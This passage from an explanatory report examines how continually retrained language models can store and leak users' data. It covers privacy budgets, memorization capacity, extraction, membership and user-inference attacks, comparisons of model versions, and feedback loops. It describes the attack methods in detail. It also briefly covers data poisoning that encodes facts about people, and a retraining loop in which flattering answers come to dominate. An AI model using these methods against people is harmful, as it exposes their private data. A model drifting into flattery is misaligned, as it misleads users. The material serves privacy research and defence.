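| Lifetime cap of ten rounds | At most 1 | 1 | Possible, but limited |
| 30-day expiry and a clean base | 3 | 36.5 | None |
| Updating the same weights | 0.1 | 36.5 | Possible, but limited |

Only the cap stops a daily contributor's total from growing, but it loses data from the most active users, and the operator has to keep track of who has reached the limit. In *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory*, Epasto, Lyu and Manurangsi (2026) proved that some tasks require such record-keeping. One is estimating how many users are active as people come and go. An algorithm needs very little memory for this without privacy. If it must provide user-level privacy with comparably good accuracy, it can need memory that grows with nearly the cube root of the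 number of events, even if it uses a method other than a cap. A service that wants to learn little about its users may therefore have to keep a list of the most frequent ones.

Expiry gives the strongest guarantee about the current model. If an operator retrains a clean base model on only the last 30 days of data, older conversations have no effect on the weights, even without noise. But expiry doesn't undo earlier releases. As with the ten-bit notepad, anyone who saved the old models or their answers can combine them. Old data can also return indirectly if the operator trains on text that earlier models wrote.

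Continued updating adds the least privacy loss for someone who contributes once. Later updates on other people's data don't add to that person's total loss, because they never use the record again. Without noise in training, however, this reasoning gives no guarantee, since an old conversation may affect the weights indefinitely. *Lifelong DP* proposes a fixed limit on the privacy loss for each record, however many tasks a model later learns, but this doesn't limit the total loss for a person who keeps adding records.

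For a service with regular users, a cap combined with expiry is the safest choice, and the cap must count every use of a person's data. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany and colleagues (2026) used private data only to choose which public data to train on, but the resulting models still leaked whether particular records were in the private data.

### What a model may still learn about groups

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a model, but it allows the model to learn anything it would have learned without that data. Jain and colleagues describe the purpose of such methods as drawing conclusions about populations while protecting individuals. For example, if people in thousands of conversations who ask about a certain combination of symptoms usually have a particular illness, a model trained with strong privacy can learn this pattern. It can then infer that a new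 user has the illness, even though that user contributed nothing to its training.

The guarantee also depends on which data the operator counts as a person's own. If five friends each tell a chatbot about someone's divorce, removing that person's conversations leaves the friends' conversations in place. With user-level protection at an ε of 0.1, the combined limit for the five friends is 0.5, which still offers some protection. For a fact that 1,000 users mention, the limit is 100, which is too high to offer any protection.

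This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about systems that learn to satisfy human judges. If 1,000 reviewers rate a model's answers, the noise added in private training can hide what one unusual reviewer tends to miss, but it will barely obscure a kind of error that most of them miss. The next model can then learn to make such errors.

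## Measuring how many bits a model update can hold

Differential privacy adds noise to hide each person's effect on a model. An operator could instead make each update so small that it has little room for facts about anyone. An update's file size sets a hard limit on how much it can hold, and experiments measure how much of that space training can fill.

### Counting memorized bits

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can be used to compress text. The higher the probability of a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode. If training on a text reduces that number, the model has learned something. With ordinary text, though, it is hard to tell whether the model has stored that particular text or has just become better at predicting English.

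*How much do language models memorize?* avoids this problem by training models on random tokens. Each sequence contains 64 tokens from a set of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and the sequence takes 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can encode them in fewer than 704 bits on average only by storing information about the sequences themselves. If a trained model can encode one in 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604. The researchers added up the memorized bits and repeated the test with larger datasets until the total stopped growing, which it does at the model's capacity.

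For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space stored nothing. These figures are minimums, because a better training method might fit more in. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, although the models measured were far smaller.

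Real-world facts also take up capacity in a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models of known size on factual questions, many of them obscure. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning skills now fit into smaller models than before. A tight limit on size should therefore exclude facts about people more reliably than it excludes skills.

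### How much an adapter can store

Operators often update a model without changing most of it. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the operator freezes the model's weights and trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers. The weights in one part of a model form a grid, and LoRA adds to this grid the product of two much thinner grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains nearly 17 million numbers. The smallest possible adapter for it has one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total. An adapter's *rank* is the number of these column-and-row pairs. The adapter can be stored in a separate file, so the operator can restore the original model by removing it.

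In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) ran the random-token test on adapters. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained the whole model. On two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. On the small model, measurements from the shortest training runs were 14 to 34% lower than those from the longest, so a short test can underestimate an adapter's capacity and make it look safer than it is.

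An adapter's capacity depends on more than its number of parameters. Adapters stored about 1.5 times as much in the layers that process each token separately as in the attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, and more than four times as much on one Qwen model. Adapters also don't need a trained model underneath them to store information. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the outputs, adapters on a model with random weights stored slightly more than adapters on a trained one.

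An ordinary adapter can hold plenty of information about users. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters and could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That is 80 bits for each of a million users, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person on Earth. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, language models usually need around one bit per token to encode the text they train on. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 80,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

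### Planted secrets

Training methods differ in how much of this room they use. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Both methods trained the same kind of adapter on the same 2,000 questions, three times over.

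Most of the questions asked for a detail from a personnel record included in the question, so the model could answer by reading the record. The researchers mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only in the training targets. Some of these answers were random two-digit codes (6.6 bits each), and others were random eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each).

Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. Repeating a secret greatly increased the amount stored. An eight-digit secret that appeared once in the data left 4.5 bits in the adapter on average, enough to narrow 90 million possible numbers to about 4 million. One that appeared four times left 18.9 bits, and one that appeared sixteen times left 23.8. A user who gives the same phone number in several conversations is therefore at much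 greater risk than one who gives it once.

By the same measure, GRPO stored none of the secrets, because the model could learn a secret only by guessing it. It never produced a correct eight-digit number. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, it made 1,536 attempts, and at most ten were right. A code did become slightly more likely the more often the model had guessed it, but the measure counts this as zero because the model still did worse on the codes than someone guessing evenly among all two-digit numbers.

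GRPO does store answers that the model often produces. In a second test, on adding three-digit numbers, the model was right 77% of the time before training. Both methods raised this to about 94%. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The comparison covers one small model and two artificial tasks, so the threefold difference may not hold elsewhere.

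### Why a reward carries so little

Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning stores little information in a model because its training signal carries little. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the target answer provides information. In *policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a whole answer and receives a single score.

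The update from one answer is the change to the weights that would make the answer more likely, multiplied by the *advantage*, which measures how much better the score was than expected. Calculating the change doesn't require knowing whether the answer was right, so only the advantage depends on what the scorer rewards. By the data processing inequality, the update can reveal no more about the scorer's standards than the advantage does. If the answer is scored only as right or wrong, that is at most one bit, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

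An answer provides the full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. With a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits per answer, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. The one-bit argument puts a low limit on each answer, but these small amounts add up over a long training run. Thinking Machines Lab estimates a maximum of 320,000 bits for one of its experiments, which used about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the estimate is 5.3 million bits.

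The argument also doesn't limit what an update reveals about the *prompt*. The model reads the prompt every time it attempts an answer, and the prompt affects how the weights change. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with automatically checked answers. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the paper's test ranked the training prompt higher about 80% of the time. It worked less well on prompts that the model could already answer reliably. The result shows that prompts leave traces, but detecting whether a given prompt was in the training set is far easier than recovering an unknown one.

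In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) limit these traces by adding noise to the combined update from all the answers to one prompt. With ε at 8, training kept 85 to 90% of its usual gains on two sets of maths problems. An ε of 8 is a loose privacy guarantee, and it covers a single prompt rather than everything one person wrote.

Facts that are easy to guess are another exception. A model will almost never guess an eight-digit number, but it can easily guess whether someone has diabetes or their birth month. Once a correct guess earns a reward, training makes that answer more likely, and the answer contains the whole fact. Many sensitive facts about people have only a few likely values, so the results for eight-digit secrets understate the risk of reinforcement learning for such facts.

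More detailed feedback also carries more information. A user's five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits about their judgement, and a written correction can carry much more if the model trains on its text. In *on-policy distillation*, a teacher model gives token-by-token feedback on the student's own answers. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied a version in which the teacher's feedback draws on a reference answer, and found that an attacker could detect which records were in the training set without needing the answers the student wrote during training.

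### A 26-byte update

If the useful signal in reinforcement learning is small, a very small update might be enough to hold it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* with a method called TinyLoRA. The method takes the main directions in which each of the model's weight matrices already acts and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that control the mixture, and many layers can share them.

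Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total, with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run scored about 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers had room for only 208.

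The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model learned. In another experiment in the same paper, with different training data and a different test set-up, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. The original training data for Qwen models may also have included similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers to do equally well.

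Very small updates can work outside maths too. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained an ordinary adapter as a teacher, then distilled it into a tiny one using TinyLoRA, with each trained number rounded to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits. The tiny adapter kept 84 to 97% of the performance of an ordinary adapter. Its size still limits what the final model can hold, however much the teacher learned, but an operator who wanted to keep that limit would have to delete the teacher.

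### Stacking updates or starting again

Suppose a 208-bit update is the only state the solver keeps. The bound for a solver with *b* bits of state then applies with *b* = 208, provided that the base model and the random matrices do not depend on the conversations used to produce the update. If the operator tried 1,024 sets of random matrices and kept the one that worked best on user data, that choice could carry another ten bits.

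Now suppose that the operator makes a new update every five hours, as one company has done with its model, for a total of 1,752 updates in a year. What the solver can hold at the end of the year depends on how the operator combines them:

| How the operator makes each update | Most the solver can hold about users | Conversations that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it to all the earlier ones, with new random matrices each time | 364,416 bits, or about 45 kilobytes | The whole year's |
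| Keeps training the same 13 numbers | 208 bits | The whole year's |
| Starts from a clean base and uses only the latest five hours of data | 208 bits | The latest five hours' |

Forty-five kilobytes is enough for a short file on each of several hundred people. With either of the other two methods, the total stays at 208 bits no matter how many years the operator continues, but someone who saved all 1,752 versions of the model could still collect up to 45 kilobytes from them.

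Nobody has shown that real user feedback fits into an update this small. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, a program could check every answer, and many examples pointed towards the same improvement. But users disagree with one another, and their complaints concern thousands of unrelated things. A 208-bit update that had to make 1,000 unrelated corrections would have about a fifth of a bit for each. Each new fact also needs its own space, and learning from written corrections requires supervised training, which did poorly at this size. The method may become more practical as models grow, because Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to get close to their best results, but they tested this only on maths.

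Even 208 bits could do harm. They are enough to identify six people in the world, at 33 bits each, or twenty employees of a company with a thousand staff, at ten bits each. They could also record one yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone is pregnant, about each of 208 people on a known list. Ordinary training on maths problems is unlikely to encode information this way, but the size limit does not rule it out, and someone who can add examples to the training data might try to cause it.

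## Experiments that extract user data from fine-tuned models

The size of an update limits how much it can store about users, but an attacker still has to extract that information. To measure how much an attacker can extract, researchers fine-tune models on known data and then attack them. They have recovered names, email addresses and travel bookings, although some of these successes were probably good guesses.

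### How the tests work

*Verbatim memorization* means that a model's weights store a passage of training text word for word, or nearly so. *Extraction* means recovering that text by querying the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that a model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the data are absent.

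The usual extraction test gives the model the opening of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out coincidence. Most personal details are much shorter, and a model might guess a surname by luck, so a careful experiment runs the same test on a control model that never saw the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pioneered this work by recovering individual training passages from the language model GPT-2.

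*Membership inference* tests only whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the tester compares the text's probability with a baseline, such as its probability under another model. Attackers often combine membership inference with extraction by generating many candidate texts and using membership scores to choose the one most likely to be training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tried this on passages from the original training data of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Most of the specialised scores worked about as well as choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability.

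Membership tests can also mislead. Al Sahili and colleagues describe benchmarks in which the texts outside the training set came from a later period than those inside it. A program that only counted words could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly without using the model.

### Bookings and medical records

A *task bot* is a chatbot that completes a specific job, such as booking a restaurant. During the conversation, it keeps a structured summary of what the user wants, for example a Spanish restaurant at 19:00 for three people. Its training data include such summaries from earlier conversations. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 8,438 conversations and then tried to recover the summaries from the model.

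The researchers first gave the bot only the words that introduce a summary. They generated 10,000 samples and kept the 100 with the best membership scores. With the most successful method, 42 of these 100 contained only details that appeared together in a real summary. An attacker who already knew part of a real summary, such as the hotel in someone's travel plan, had more success. In the best case, over 70% of the top 100 samples were correct.

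These percentages describe the attacker's best candidates, not the share of the training data that leaked. Some of the matches reveal little. Many customers would book a Friday train for two people, and a bot could produce that detail without having memorized any of their conversations.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot recover the conversations themselves, because the bot reads them during training but never learns to write them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also leak text that it only reads during training. In their largest test on medical records, models learned to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. People's names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a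 name and the name's first letter, then checked whether the model completed the name.

Given the first letter, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 46 on average afterwards. Without the first letter, it completed about one both before and after. These results show a small leak. A model with 8 billion parameters completed 83 names before fine-tuning and only 48 afterwards. The original model had presumably never seen these private records, but it may have guessed common names or picked them up from the prompt, so a correct name is not enough to show memorization.

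Repetition mattered less than in the experiment with planted secrets, where the model learned to give the secrets as answers. In the medical records, a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, which were irrelevant to the task. The model memorized these names only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger.

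### Which stages of feedback training keep user data

Companies often train models on users' feedback in three stages. After supervised fine-tuning, a separate *reward model* learns from people's ratings to score answers, and its scores then guide reinforcement learning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested what a model memorizes at each stage. They used about 6,500 artificial Python programs instead of real users' code. They counted an example as memorized if the trained model reproduced it almost exactly and a control model did not.

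| How the programs entered training | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| As examples to copy | 17.6% |
| As data for the reward model | 0.9% |
| As prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |
| Through direct preference learning | 18.2–19.5% |

*Direct preference learning* skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. The large difference fits the argument that a score carries little information, since direct preference learning uses the full text instead. The comparison is not exact, because Pappu and colleagues used different models for direct preference learning. The type of data also mattered. Models trained with direct preference learning memorized only 0.6% of a second set of programs, which contained file paths with made-up names.

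Reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what the model had memorized earlier. Of 319 programs memorized in the first stage, between 43 and 47% were still memorized after the last stage. The model initially reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 12.6 to 54.8% of them, depending on how strongly training penalized it for departing from its earlier behavior.

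An operator who wants to learn from users' ratings can therefore reduce the risk by using the ratings only to train a reward model. But the reward model fits the data closely and gives clearly different scores to the good and bad examples it trained on, so the operator must keep it private or delete it.

### Old data that resurfaces

More training can make personal data easier to extract from a model that seemed to forget them while training on other data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on names and email addresses from the energy company Enron. Further training on unrelated text then made the addresses harder to recover.

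To attack a model, the researchers asked it to guess people's addresses, then fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, without checking whether they were right. Across six models, this raised the number of addresses recovered from a list of 100 by 6 to 21, with the largest gain from 42 to 63. A matched model that had never seen the 100 addresses produced 13 of them both before and after the same update, so the attack had recovered information from the earlier training. The attack worked even when all the guesses were about other people, raising the total from 42 to about 57.

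Email addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name, which made this task easier. The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random answers. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. But operators regularly fine-tune their own models, and even 50 randomly chosen guesses raised the total from 42 to 53. An operator who trains on text that the model wrote might accidentally revive old data, so the results of a privacy test on one version may not hold for the next.

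### Comparing two versions of a model

An attacker who has two versions of a model can look for text that is more probable under the newer one. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) scores a phrase by subtracting the old model's probability for each word from the new model's and adding up the differences. A word whose probability rises from 1% to 81% adds 0.8 to the score. Ordinary phrases score close to zero because both models give them similar probabilities. The attacker builds up phrases one word at a time, keeping those with the highest scores, and needs no prior knowledge of the data.

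In one test, the researchers added messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics to a training set of 20 million tokens from Reddit. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the new messages and never in the Reddit data. Given the word "Turkey", a search that compared the old and new models ranked this phrase second among its results. A search that used only the new model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

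The same method can expose data that an operator deletes. If the operator retrains the model without one user's messages, the text that becomes less probable indicates what those messages contained. Anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, so a request for deletion may make the user's data easier to identify.

Adding other data to the update did not hide the new text when the researchers retrained the model from scratch. For one planted five-word phrase, the score stayed at about 3.0 out of 5, even when there was as much extra data as original data. Withholding the updated model until it had been trained further on public data worked better, reducing a score of about 3.3 to 0.26.

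Frequent releases increase the risk that user data can be extracted. An operator who releases a new version every five hours gives an observer 1,751 pairs of neighbouring versions to compare in a year, and each pair differs by only a few hours of conversations. The operator could reduce this risk by releasing fewer versions and by always finishing training on data that doesn't come from users. However, the experiments used small models, and the attacker could see the probability of every possible next word. The attack was weaker when the attacker could see only the few most likely words, and most chatbots show no probabilities.

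### Detecting whether a model used someone's data

*User inference* is an attack that tests whether a model was trained on any of a particular person's data. The attacker needs samples of the person's writing, but these don't have to be from the training data. For each sample, the attacker divides its probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under a similar model that never trained on the person's data, and takes the logarithm. If the average of these logarithms is high enough, the attacker concludes that the person's data were in the training set.

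In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a person's writing had been used to fine-tune a model. They used GPT-Neo models fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news articles and Enron emails, and kept back 10% of each person's writing for the attacker. The attack's success varied between datasets and was sometimes nearly perfect. The email data came from only 136 senders, so each had much more influence on the model than a typical user of a large service would.

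They also proved a limit on the average score, under the simplifying assumption that both models match their data perfectly. The limit is the person's share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Someone who supplied 1% of the data would have a limit ten times higher than an equally distinctive person who supplied 0.1%. Small habits can make someone much easier to detect. In tests with artificial users, adding the same feature to all of a user's messages, much like an email signature, improved the attack by up to 40%.

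The fact that someone's data was used to fine-tune a model can itself be sensitive, for example if the operator used only data from people with a rare disease. An attacker can also use this fact to choose whose data to try to extract next.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model less discreet

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also make a model worse at judging what it should share. For example, an assistant with access to a user's medical records should leave the user's diagnosis out of a message to their employer about a meeting, even if nobody tells it to.

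One experiment used 3,000 examples of office tasks, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant, and in the other it asked the user's permission first. The first kind contained no privacy violations, since the assistant was allowed to use the files. But models trained on it became less accurate on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 unrelated scenarios about what to share. Their accuracy fell by a relative 70% on average, so a model that began at 90% would fall to 27%. Models trained on the more cautious answers lost less than 1.5%.

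Real conversations had a smaller effect. Training two OpenAI models on emotional conversations reduced their accuracy by 20 to 24%, training on customer support conversations reduced it by 17 to 19%, and training on maths problems made almost no difference. Scores on a standard test of whether models refuse harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the problem. The six models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now several generations old, and newer ones may be more robust.

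A reset between episodes doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the information is in the current context. Training an assistant on users' conversations to make it more attentive may also make it more likely to reveal what the next user tells it, even if it has memorized nothing about earlier users.

### What lowers the risk

**Removing repetition.** Kandpal and colleagues found that user inference became harder when they removed duplicates from each person's data, and also when they limited how much each person contributed. But the attack could still succeed without duplicates, and limits on contributions are practical only for services with many users. Data preparation can also introduce repetition. Zhang and colleagues note that a task bot usually trains on each turn of a conversation separately, along with the turns before it, so a preference stated in the first of ten turns can appear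 in all ten examples. They suggest training on whole conversations instead.

Szep's team trained on its data 10 to 25 times, which gives a model more chance to memorize than a single pass would. In research that Al Sahili and colleagues review, even strong membership attacks had limited success on models trained on their data only once. An operator who trains on each conversation once may therefore leak less than many of these experiments suggest.

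A model cannot memorize personal details that are missing from its training data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the control model, trained without the addresses, produced far fewer of them than the model trained with them. But the operator has to remove the details before training, because removing them from a published copy afterwards can help an attacker.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) extracted personal details from diffusion language models, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. They fine-tuned one on Enron emails, then gave it the same emails with the personal details blanked out. It restored 40.5% of the missing email addresses. Across their tests, this approach recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as giving the model only the text before each gap. Further fine-tuning did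 not eliminate what the models had memorized. Removing names from the training data leaves a person's writing style in place, so user inference (detecting whether a person's data was used for fine-tuning) may still work.

**Unlearning and training against disclosure.** *Unlearning* is meant to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested a method that lowers the probability of selected names, as well as noisy training and a form of preference learning that rewards the model for masking names. The table shows how many names each model completed correctly in the hospital test when given the first letter.

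| Treatment | 1-billion-parameter model, average | 8-billion-parameter model, one run |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 48 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 27 | 50 |
| Unlearning after fine-tuning | 29 | 51 |
| Preference learning after fine-tuning | 31 | 3 |

On the smaller model, each method brought the total close to the 25 names that the original model could complete, so many of the remaining names may be guesses. On the larger model, only preference learning helped. It reduced the total far below the original model's, which suggests that it taught the model to withhold names in general. The memorized names may still be in the weights, and further fine-tuning could expose them. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its safety training and then extracted news articles that it had memorized.

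Szep's team tried to prevent memorization by penalising the smaller model for predicting names during fine-tuning itself, but the two training goals worked against each other. The model produced 6,841 correct completions, up from 91 in a comparable run, although these included only 142 different names.

Unlearning can also be incomplete. In Li and colleagues' tests, their attack recovered almost nothing extra after explicit unlearning, but even the stronger of two unlearning settings left 32% of the addresses recoverable without any attack. They also cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning reversed unlearning. Retraining without the data is more thorough, but it produces the two model versions required for Zanella-Béguelin's comparison.

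### Why extraction tests can mislead

Some tests overstate memorization because the prompt reveals too much of the text. Cooper criticises a study that reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 90% of some copyrighted books. Each prompt contained a detailed summary about half as long as the passage it described. The researchers generated 100 versions of every passage and counted any run of five words that matched the book, even if it appeared in only one version. Cooper accepts that the study also found real matches hundreds of words long, but argues that the 90% figure needed a control for coincidental matches.

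Tests on user data have similar weaknesses. An attacker would rarely know the exact 50 tokens before a patient's name, and the original models' scores show how much such a prompt can help. Planted secrets can also exaggerate the risk, because researchers choose how often to repeat them and know which question to ask. Simple prompts can understate it by missing data that a more skilful attacker would find. The most convincing results come from experiments with a matched control, such as Li and colleagues' test on email addresses.

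Mireshghallah and Li object that even a perfect extraction test would miss most of the harm to privacy. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), they list four other ways in which language models can expose people:

- A provider can reveal stored chats through a security breach or a misleading consent process.
- An AI agent can pass on private information from its context.
- A model can infer someone's location or age from harmless-looking text.
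- A search tool can gather scattered public facts about one person.

A review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences found that 92% concerned either memorization or the protection of stored chats. This figure doesn't show how often each kind of harm occurs. But a model that passes every extraction test can still expose people in other ways, which matters for any operator who relies on those tests.

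## Experiments on combining scattered traces across training rounds

Extraction attacks look for text that a model has stored, but a model might also combine hints from many messages during training and learn something about a user that no single message contains. For example, a user might mention a tram line in one conversation and the view of a cathedral in another, which together could reveal the city. Experiments with artificial data show that models can combine hints this way, but not reliably.

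### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and an unnamed place such as "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a large circle, and it takes about three to determine its location. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and they added noise to the distances, so each example revealed little about the location.

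The researchers did this for five cities, including Paris and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. They questioned the model without putting any of the examples in its context. It named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 examples in its context and allowed no written reasoning, so the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the city during training.

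Another task required much more evidence. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence. Models trained on individual tosses often gave the wrong figure, but in 22 of 24 cases the probability they assigned to "0.8" was enough to tell which coin they had trained on. GPT-3.5 also did well at parity learning, assigning the correct values an average probability of 80%. Raz's theorem does not rule this out, because a model's weights provide far more memory than the theorem requires for a secret this short.

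The models failed to define some of the more complicated arithmetic functions from examples of their results. They also did poorly, though better than chance, when the data mixed two functions and named neither. A label such as "City 50337" seems to help a model connect the examples, and an account name could do the same in user data. Removing account names should make it harder for a model to combine hints about one person, but may not prevent it from doing so. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, so these results may understate what current models can do.

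Models can also describe tendencies they picked up in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained to choose risky options could sometimes report that they were risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to draw inferences about later data. If an operator keeps retraining the same weights, a detail a user mentions in March could therefore help the model interpret one from September. Training on narrow data can also have broad effects on a model's behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained on nineteenth-century bird names and began to act as if it were living in that century.

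The city experiment comes closest to showing that a model can build up knowledge of one person, because all the hints concern one hidden fact about a single thing. But it used far more relevant data than most users provide. A user would have to send 14 messages a day for a year to write 5,000, and most would be about something else.

### When accepted answers become training data

Users also leave traces by choosing between a model's outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers may train a later model on them. Each choice reveals a little about what people like, and retraining combines the choices.

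Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this loop leads. In their model, every output has a score r, and a user who sees K outputs picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r. The next model trains on the chosen outputs and learns to produce them in the same proportions. If K is very large, each round changes the share of any output according to a simple rule:

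new share = old share × e^r / (average of e^r over all outputs).

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and that a user who sees one flattering and one blunt answer picks the flattering one two times out of three. The share of flattering answers then grows as follows:

| Rounds of retraining | Users choose between two answers | Users choose among very many answers |
|---|---|---|
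| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 18% |
| 3 | 21% | 47% |
| 5 | 34% | 78% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |

A mild preference thus comes to dominate, although nobody tells the model what users prefer. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round at least in proportion to its variance. The process stops only when all the outputs have the same score, the highest the original model could reach. The loop cannot produce anything the original model never produced.

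The proof assumes that all users share one fixed set of preferences, that scores have an upper limit, and that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. It also assumes that the operator trains only on chosen outputs. Mixing in original data slows or stops the drift. In the two-answer example, if two thirds of each round's training data come from the original mix, the share of flattering answers levels off at about 12%.

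An experiment on small pictures showed the same pattern. When a program favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When the program favoured pictures it could classify confidently, some kinds of object became much more common than others, though nobody had intended this. Mixing in real pictures kept the proportions roughly equal. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the selectors were malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed, and warns that users' tastes and the model may drift together.

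The loop can also improve a language model's skills. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model attempted planning puzzles, a program standing in for users picked out the correct solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the next version on them. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles in two of the domains and five times as many in the third. The researchers also proved that training on accepted answers is a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for an accepted answer and zero for a rejected one. An operator who trains on whatever users keep is therefore optimizing a reward that nobody has written down or checked.

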